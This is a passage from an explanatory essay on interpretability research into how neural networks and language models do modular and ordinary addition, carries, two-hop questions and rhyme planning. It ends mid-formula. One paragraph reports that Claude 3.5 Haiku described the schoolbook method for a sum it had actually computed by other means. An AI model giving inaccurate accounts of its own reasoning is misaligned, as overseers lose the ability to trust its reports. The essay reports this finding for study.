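The trouble is that the neighbours of the right answer, 12 and 2, score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network gets around this by using several frequencies and adding up the scores. With k = 5, each hour moves the hand by 150°, so an answer that is one hour off scores −0.87. That frequency has its own near misses, at five hours off, but k = 1 gives those a low score. Adding k = 3 completes the set:

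| Hours from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Nanda and colleagues' transformer used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is 8 too high, but frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.99. Both give scores above 0.96 to an answer that is 16 too high, and frequency 52 is needed to lower that answer's total score.

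The steps correspond closely to the parts of a transformer. The first layer of weights supplied the sines and cosines. Attention can multiply because it weights one quantity by another, and two of the four heads formed products of sines and cosines. The MLP layer finished the sums of products, and the output weights computed the scores.

Nanda and colleagues describe one step, in which each head assigns an attention score to a number, as "just a lookup table", with one entry per number. The first layer is also a table in this sense. But each number appears in 225 of the 12,769 sums, and the network uses the same entry in all of them, because later steps combine the entries. The network therefore stores 113 angles for each frequency and uses one shared procedure, whereas a lookup table of answers would have an entry for every sum.

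### Taking out the algorithm

Waves in the weights might be only a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by intervening on the network. They measured its loss, which is zero if it gives the right answer a probability of 1 and about 4.7 if it gives all 113 answers equal probability. The trained network's loss on the held-out sums was 0.00000024.

The proposed algorithm uses only ten directions in the MLP layer's activity, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers removed those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. When they kept those ten and removed everything else, the loss fell by half. A network that had stored the sums separately would not improve after losing almost all of its activity. The researchers trained the other four networks in the same way, but from different random starting weights. Each used three or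 four frequencies, mostly different ones, and responded to removal in the same way.

They then made the same edits to snapshots of the network from earlier in training. Keeping only the frequencies that the finished algorithm uses showed how well the algorithm worked at that point. Removing those frequencies and testing on the training sums showed how much the network could still do from memory.

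| Phase | Epochs | Loss from memory alone (training sums) | Loss from the algorithm alone | Whole network on held-out sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | fails |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | still fails |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | suddenly succeeds |

For 8,000 epochs, the network kept getting its training sums right while it changed from using memorised answers to using an algorithm. The algorithm was in place before accuracy on held-out sums jumped. The network still got those sums wrong because remnants of memorisation added noise to its scores, and accuracy rose once training had removed those remnants.

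The main cause of this replacement seems to be weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising needs more total weight for each extra training sum, whereas the algorithm needs the same amount however many sums it covers. With enough training sums, the algorithm can fit them using less weight, and weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as this kind of competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other restraint on complexity. Weight decay can't be strictly necessary, however, since Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run.

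Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, give more evidence that the internal change comes first. They trained 20 small networks on sums modulo 31, using a method that takes steps of fixed length even when the gradient is small. During a stretch of training they had chosen beforehand, the loss on the training sums varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on held-out sums rose from zero to above 90%. At intervals, they also fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden activity, using only the training sums. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out sums more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output did, which shows that the hidden layer could already support correct answers before the network produced them.

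### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that learn modular addition can find different procedures. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers on sums modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they called the clock. The other had fixed attention weights, so its attention could not multiply inputs together, and it used a method they called the pizza.

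The pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). This lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The score is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

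If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, this factor is zero. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so they don't distinguish the two sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, though some come close. Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by reducing the second transformer to a single circle. It got 32.8% of all sums right, and its failures depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on the others. The clock transformer, also with three circles, got 100% right. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once, and others used arrangements that were not circles.

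In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these are versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the right answer is where the groups overlap.

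They also proved how many frequencies this takes, assuming that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. With m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the size of the clock. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough, close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a clock with a million numbers, twelve are enough, although the full table would have a trillion entries. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks did grow in this way. The common description is a loose one, since it leaves out how a network computes each clue, but it explains why networks that differ in their details all need so few frequencies.

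He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trace where the frequencies come from. In their networks, each neuron starts with a random mixture of all possible frequencies. The frequency that starts out strong, with its input and output waves nearly aligned, grows fastest and crowds out the rest. A single neuron does not reliably indicate the sum, but with enough neurons most of the errors cancel. In an idealised version with p = 23, the scores for 3 + 10 are in the proportions 10.5 for the right answer, 13, 4.75 for each of the wrong answers 6 (3 + 3) and 20 (10 + 10), and −1 for every other answer.

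According to He and colleagues, even the memorising phase is a disturbed form of the circular solution, with many frequencies still growing in each neuron. At that stage, their network got the training sums right, and also the same sums with the numbers swapped. Its success on the swapped sums wasn't yet generalisation, because the network added the two inputs together before processing them and so couldn't detect their order. It failed on all other held-out sums.

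Networks use the same method in other tasks. Multiplication modulo a prime had looked harder to interpret because researchers saw a jumble of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the wrong choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Arranging the numbers by exponent instead of size leaves a few clear frequencies and shows that the network is again adding on a circle. So failing to find an algorithm in a network is weak evidence that there isn't one.

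Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found the same behaviour in an image generator. Their network received pictures of two handwritten letters representing numbers from 0 to 22 and had to draw the letter for their sum, starting from random noise. They trained it on 90% of the pairs and kept each pair and its reverse together in either the training set or the test set, so the network could not answer a test pair by recalling the same numbers in the opposite order. The network memorised first and generalised much later, and its activity contained the products of sines and cosines that the trigonometric identities require. When each letter came in 256 different handwritings, the network did the arithmetic early in the drawing process and refined the picture afterwards. If the researchers inserted a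 wrong letter early on, the network could correct it, but not after a certain point.

### When networks keep memorising

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, examined when the change fails to happen. The experiments used a transformer with only 11,856 parameters and clocks of at most 10 numbers, and a run counted as a success if it got at least 70% of held-out cases right. All runs started from the same pretrained weights. Ootani repeated each condition several times, varying details such as the order of the training examples. The repeats were useful because runs with the same settings often gave opposite results.

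The share of the table used for training mattered. For the task (ab + cd) modulo 10, the network failed in all ten runs when it trained on about 8% of the cases, and succeeded in all five when it trained on 40%. With modulo 7, 10% of the cases was enough. Weight decay helped only up to a point. For simple addition modulo 10, the success rate was 20% without weight decay, 90% at a setting of 0.1 and zero at 1, which was strong enough to prevent learning.

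Near the threshold, even rounding errors could change whether a run succeeded. Changing the number of processor threads alters the order in which a computer adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the result. This reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 runs, though the total number of successes did not clearly change (74 and 81). Whether a network of this size learns a table or a general solution can therefore depend on luck.

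Ootani says the networks that failed computed "an aperiodic lookup", meaning that their outputs lacked the regular waves of the successful ones. Their failure on held-out sums is better evidence that they were memorising, because the right answers to modular sums form a periodic pattern and any network that gives them will have periodic outputs, whatever its method. The successful networks did not arrange their number symbols on a circle, so the clock that Nanda and colleagues found in a larger transformer is not the only way to generalise.

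Another of Ootani's experiments shows how small tables can look like a general solution. A single network trained on 160 examples of (ab + cd) modulo 10 failed in every run. Ootani then trained one network to multiply and another to add, with 80 examples each. At the better weight-decay setting, this pair succeeded in all ten runs. Each network has only 100 possible inputs, so 80 examples cover most of them. In one run, the pair was right 97% of the time when the adding network had trained on the final addition, but only 10% of the time when it had not. Most of the apparent generalisation in that run came from combining memorised entries in new ways, much as in Gray's program built from truth tables.

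### Where the memorised answers go

The evidence so far suggests that one mechanism takes over from another, separate one. Since MLP layers seem to store facts, they might hold the memorised sums, with attention taking over when the network generalises. Kai Hidajat and colleagues predicted such a sequence in 2026. In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) tested the prediction on two-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 47. Yang replaced the activity of different parts with averages, in every combination, and measured how much each part contributed to the right answers.

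In all 12 runs, attention already contributed more to the training answers than the MLP layers did when the networks had memorised the training sums but could not yet generalise. As the networks began to generalise, all the parts became more useful on held-out sums by similar amounts, but the form of the activity changed. In the first attention layer, most of the gain over the neighbouring MLP layer came from waves at a few frequencies, and the last MLP layer carried most of their effect to the output. The networks had recoded the information in a circuit they already used, rather than switching from one module to another. Replacing activity with averages can put a network into states that never occur naturally, but the main results held when Yang used activity from other sums instead.

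In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) also found an overlap between memorisation and a learned rule, using wrong labels that a network could fit only by memorising them. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a wrong answer with every digit changed. The network first gave correct answers even to the mislabelled sums, and learned the wrong labels only later. This order is the reverse of grokking, presumably because the rule already fitted 95% of a large training set and only the exceptions remained to be memorised.

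After the network had learned the wrong labels for some sums, it still computed the correct answers to them, but later layers overrode these with the memorised ones. Du and colleagues applied the output layer to the activity partway through the network's layers. For the mislabelled sums, this gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. By the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

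Memorisation changed how individual neurons responded to particular sums. One neuron responded when the total was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The network had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is really 7564. After memorisation, the neuron kept its general pattern, but its activity for this sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring the neurons' activity from before memorisation removed most of the wrong answers, and the network got all the held-out sums right.

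A second task tested whether the memorised answers depend on the general computation. The network had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires finding Adam's mentor first. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor from the network's activity, the network also got worse at recalling wrong answers it had memorised. A table of memorised answers would not need this step, because it can go straight from the question to the stored name.

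They conclude that the network does not store exceptions in a lookup table, partly because disabling important attention heads harmed memorised answers only moderately. This result rules out only a table whose entries fail completely when a key is slightly damaged. The overlapping memories in MLP layers tolerate inexact keys, and some would still call them a table. The experiment with the mentor is stronger evidence against a lookup table, because it shows that recall partly relied on an intermediate result.

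### Is it just interpolation on a circle?

A critic could accept that the network places numbers on circles and still say that it interpolates. Sines and cosines are smooth, so nearby points get similar scores, and a held-out sum always lies among training sums. On this view, the network has arranged the numbers so that it can estimate held-out answers from nearby training examples.

But the network learned this arrangement, since it started with symbols that were all equally different from one another. The arrangement also differs from the ordinary order of the numbers. On the circle for frequency 14, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, and each of the other four frequencies has a different order. Even if the network had known the ordinary order from the start, predicting from the most similar sums would not have worked. The four sums closest to 27 + 35 change one of the numbers by 1, so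 their answers are 61 or 63, and any vote among the closest cases would favour those answers over 62.

The trained network answers without looking up any of its training sums. It computes the cosine and sine of the total, an intermediate result that no training example contained. When researchers remove the directions that represent this result, the network fails on all kinds of sums. This can still be described as prediction with a learned measure of similarity, but as with Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine, that description doesn't rule out an algorithm.

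The critic is right that the network's algorithm works only for a fixed list of numbers. The network has angles only for the 113 symbols it trained on, so it can't handle a 114th or switch to a clock of a different size, as someone who understood modular addition could. Within that list, the algorithm covers far more sums than it has parts.

### From small networks to large ones

These experiments show that ordinary training can replace memorised answers with an algorithm, even in a network with ample room for the whole table. They don't show how often this happens in a large language model. The transformers trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, usually with strong weight decay, and had a single task with an exact, compact solution. A language model trains on trillions of tokens, most of which it sees only a few times, and must use the same weights for many tasks.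 Some of those tasks, such as recalling the birthdays of obscure people, have no compact solution.

Nanda and colleagues also point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task. They could remove the algorithm's frequencies from early snapshots because they had already worked out the finished algorithm, which nobody can do for a whole language model. The sharp jump may also be specific to this set-up, since it disappears with enough data.

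The overlap between memory and computation seems more likely to carry over to language models, since Du and colleagues found it in two different tasks, though both used small networks trained from scratch. If it does, a language model that gives a memorised wrong answer may still be running the general method internally. But language models may not add numbers on circles as these networks do. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and numbers in text come with digits and a familiar order, which makes other methods possible.

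## How do language models add numbers?

The transformers in the last section learned only modular arithmetic. A language model learns ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text, and when it answers a sum without written working, it must find the answer in one forward pass. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would easily fit in the model's weights, so researchers have looked inside models as they add. They have found models using both lookup and computation to produce a single answer.

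### 36 + 59

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for the MLP layers, made of millions of units called features. Only a few hundred features are active at a time, and many have one recognisable meaning. The researchers then traced which features affected which others as the model worked out the answer.

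The model uses two main paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

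Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature because it goes straight from a pair of digits to a stored result, much as people remember that 6 + 9 is 15. They explain that the model needs this step because a feature, like a neuron, responds only if its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold. A single feature that detected every sum equal to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, would also respond wrongly to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because its totals for the first two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for the other two. A neuron that recognises several athletes by name would have the same problem. The model avoids this by first detecting particular pairs and then pooling them.

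The researchers tested this account by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the rest of the last-digit path weakened and the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, so the account is only approximately right.

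Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the 6-and-9 feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the next number was 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year. The journal's volumes count up from about 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A stored list of sums in the form "36 + 59 =" would not help here, because the model has to infer from the context that it should add, and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it does this.

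When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. When they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the schoolbook method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but had to learn its own way of doing them. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence for either side of this debate.

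These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tools give a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model does.

### A bag of heuristics

An earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), reached a less favourable conclusion about how language models do arithmetic. It examined how four open models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J) handled addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems in which every number was a single token.

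To find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, researchers ran it on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one part's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted the part as important if this made the right answer much less likely or the other problem's answer much more likely. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by comparing the right answer's score with the highest score. In those MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation.

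Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights favoured the numbers in that range. Others responded to numbers that leave a given remainder when divided, to a pattern of digits or to two equal numbers. It takes several such rules to determine an answer. For 226 − 68, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178, and another range rule could then single out 158. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

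They then disabled all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Because several rules support each answer, disabling one rule caused only a partial drop. In Pythia, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the rules that applied to a particular problem, reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

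Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a robust algorithm. The heuristics seemed to build up gradually during training. The researchers examined Pythia from the first snapshot that was good at arithmetic, 23,000 steps into a run of 143,000, and found the same kind of neurons responsible throughout. This differs from grokking, where an algorithm replaces memorised answers, although Pythia could have used a different mechanism before that snapshot.

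When the model got a problem wrong, the neurons whose rules matched the problem gave the right answer slightly less total support than when it got one right. A shortage of matching rules doesn't explain these mistakes, because the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from how models represent numbers. They studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

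They found that the activity for a number a is close to

a **c** + the sum over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 of [ cos(2πa/T) **u**_T + sin(2πa/T) **v**_T ],

where **c**, **u**_T and **v**_T are fixed vectors. The first term puts the numbers along a line. The others also put them on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which every tenth step is on the same side of the building but one floor higher.

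Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add on this helix with a version of the clock method from the last section. The angles for 36 and 59 add up like this:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | ending in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ending in 95 |

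As in the clock method, the extra circles help to separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6° apart on the largest one.

In GPT-J, attention first copies both helices to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number, say 12 + 59. They then replaced the activity for 12 with the fitted helix for 36 and measured how much the score of 95 rose. They compared this with inserting the full activity for 36, a general-purpose statistical summary of it that also uses nine numbers, and a polynomial in a:

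| Inserted activity | a + b | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activity | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Statistical summary | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full activity for addition, but only two thirds for multiplication by 1.5, where the general-purpose summary does better. This suggests that the models also represent numbers in some other way. The fit is also less accurate later in the computation. When the researchers modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of these lines and waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

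These percentages measure the effect on answers, not how much of the activity the helix describes, and much of the remaining activity may have nothing to do with arithmetic. A more serious gap is that Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helices for a and b go in and the helix for a + b comes out, but could not isolate the step in between. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities there. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

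### Do the accounts conflict?

The titles suggest that they do, since one paper denies that there is an algorithm and the other names it. But much of the disagreement disappears at the level of single neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of ten and computes

f( cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) − 0.9 ),

where f turns negative numbers into zero, is active only when the sum ends in 5, because the neighbouring positions reach just 0.81. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for the last digit. Replace 10 with 100, 5 with 95 and 0.9 with 0.95, and the neuron is active for sums from 90 to 100 (and from 190), so it becomes a heuristic for a range.

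*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found neurons much like these in Llama 3.1 8B. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, 0.2% of the layer's total, fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, and writes to the circle with the same period. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 distinguish odd from even answers, and switching them off shifted some probability to the numbers next to the right one.

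The model also uses these neurons for dates and times. When asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from month questions into ordinary sums, the model usually gave the number they predicted, such as 14. It sometimes gave a number 100 too high, but it never answered with a month. For these questions, more than half of the 28 neurons multiply a quantity that depends on one number by a quantity that depends on the other. Trigonometric identities need products of this kind, so this multiplication may be part of the combining step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. But for plain sums, both quantities in every neuron depend on both numbers.

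Other research has found the same parts using different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit or the tens digit of a sum, like the features in Claude. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use a shared core of neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. That activity comes from layers where the answer is already readable, so copying it may simply supply the answer. Even so, the later layers must read the activity in the same way in all three formats, which would not be necessary if each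 format had its own table.

The accounts still differ in two ways. Ameisen and colleagues found important features that waves describe badly, such as one for numbers beginning with 95. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, whereas in Claude, features form a chain in which suppressing one weakens the next. But many of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues studied respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later neurons, which makes the second difference smaller.

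### Small tables inside an algorithm

The feature for 6 and 9 can be seen as a lookup, but that doesn't mean the model has memorised the answer to 36 + 59. A child doing longhand addition also recalls 6 + 9 = 15 from a table of 100 single-digit sums. The child uses the same table for every column, and with a rule for carrying, its 100 entries are enough to add numbers of any length.

The method in Claude has a similar structure, and a simplified version shows how few table entries such a method needs. Suppose a system rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 5 and looks up the sum of the rounded numbers. Each rounding is off by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4. For 36 + 59 it looks up 35 + 60 = 95, so the answer is between 91 and 99. A second table uses the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to give the last digit of the sum, 5, and only 95 fits. This works for every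 pair of whole numbers, because no last digit occurs twice among nine consecutive numbers. For numbers from 0 to 99, the system needs 21 × 21 = 441 entries for the estimates and 100 for the last digits, so it answers 10,000 sums from 541 entries. By the definition used here it is an algorithm, since it reuses its steps and combines two intermediate results, neither of which is itself an answer.

It is a worse algorithm than longhand, however. For numbers up to 999, the table of estimates grows to 201 × 201 = 40,401 entries, while longhand still needs only 100. A model can add sizes along a line instead of storing a table, but it must then be more precise as the numbers get longer. The denial by Nikankin and colleagues can fairly be read this way, since they were looking for a robust method that works for any numbers. The method they found is compact and reusable, but only within a limited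 range. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) is more generous, treating general addition circuits as evidence of the sound internal organisation that would justify saying a model understands.

### Longer numbers

All the sums so far had answers that fit in a single token. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. There are nearly 10^30 such sums, far too many to store. The model reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, from left to right, so each digit of the answer must include any carry from columns the model has not yet written.

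Wen and colleagues argue that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the ones to 11. The amount flowing into the hundreds is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51,

which rounds down to a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6 (the full answer is 651). An estimate that is slightly off does no harm here, but it would near a whole number. If the next two columns add up to 9 and 9, the quantity is 0.99 and there is no carry, whereas 9 and 10 give 1.00 and a carry of 1.

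The model's mistakes followed this pattern. Most were off by one, and they were concentrated where the quantity was close to a whole number. The error rates were consistent with random noise of about 0.05 in the estimate. Probes on the last layer correctly read the ones digit of the column's own sum 98.6% of the time and the carry 96.8% of the time. In a separate test, combining the probe's column sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, but combining the true column sum with the probe's carry gave it only 90.5% of the time, so the carry is the weaker part. The model seems to work much as Claude does, calculating the digit exactly and estimating the size of everything to its right.

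In arithmetic too, a probe can find a value that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a given digit of a number written in another base, such as the second digit of 255 in base 16. The textbook method divides the number by a power of the base. The transformers were 99.8% accurate on new cases, and probes could read both the power and the quotient from the activity at the position that specifies which digit to find. The researchers then replaced what the output received from that position with activity from another problem. No answers changed when the other problem had a different number or base, but nearly all changed when it asked for a different digit. The output therefore depended on that position only for which digit to find, not for the quotient stored there.

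Wen and colleagues intervened on the carry by pushing the last layer's activity from the pattern typical of one carry towards that of the next, which changed the digit from 4 to 5. Answers that were already wrong by one changed with a smaller push than correct ones, as expected if they lay near the threshold. This shows that the carry estimate affects the digit the model outputs. But the intervention was in the last layer, so it is still unknown how the model arrives at the estimate.

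## Do language models work through intermediate steps before they answer?

If a language model works in steps, changing an intermediate result should change its answer in a predictable way. Questions that join two facts, which researchers call two-hop questions, are a convenient test because the link between the facts is often a single word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

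Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the whole completion from a similar sentence in its training text.

The researchers traced the model's features as they had for 36 + 59. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features made "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the model itself, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed mostly unchanged and the model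 continued with something other than a capital.

The most direct test was to replace the intermediate result. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had just looked up a stored answer to this question, there would have been no intermediate Texas step to replace.

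The tracing also showed that Dallas features made "Austin" more likely directly, without going through Texas, so the lookup explanation is partly right even for this prompt. The researchers set the Texas features to a negative multiple of their usual activity, which does more than remove them, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state required a stronger intervention, so the second step may work differently for different places.

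Each of the two steps could be a lookup of a stored fact, but together they need far fewer entries than a table of answers. Suppose a model must answer 20 questions about the home state of each of 1,000 American cities. A direct table needs 20,000 entries. A table of cities and their states, followed by a table of facts about states, needs 1,000 + 50 × 20 = 2,000. This two-step lookup is an algorithm, though a very short one, because it uses the same second table for every city.

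### Planning a rhyme

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it appears to find candidate rhymes before it starts the second line, rather than only when it reaches the end. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change at any other position had no effect on the final word. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features made a comparison more likely, which helps to explain why the model wrote "like" before the rhyme.

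The researchers also added a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, it normally wrote about "the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the tool may have failed to detect the plan. When the model does plan, its choice of each word depends partly on a word that comes later. A table of what usually follows the preceding phrase cannot represent that dependence.

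### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested intermediate results on a larger scale, using three Claude models from late 2025. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that doesn't need a trained stand-in for the model. The title compares their findings to a theory of how the brain makes information available to many processes at once, but the results on reasoning don't depend on that comparison.

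The method, called the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to write, either now or later. Let **h**_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and let **h**_final,t′ be the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The researchers computed

J_ℓ = the average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t.

The derivative is a grid of numbers, known as a Jacobian matrix. It records how much each number in the final vector changes for a tiny change in each number at layer ℓ. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 text samples. To read a vector **h** at layer ℓ, they multiplied it by J_ℓ and put the result through the model's usual last stage:

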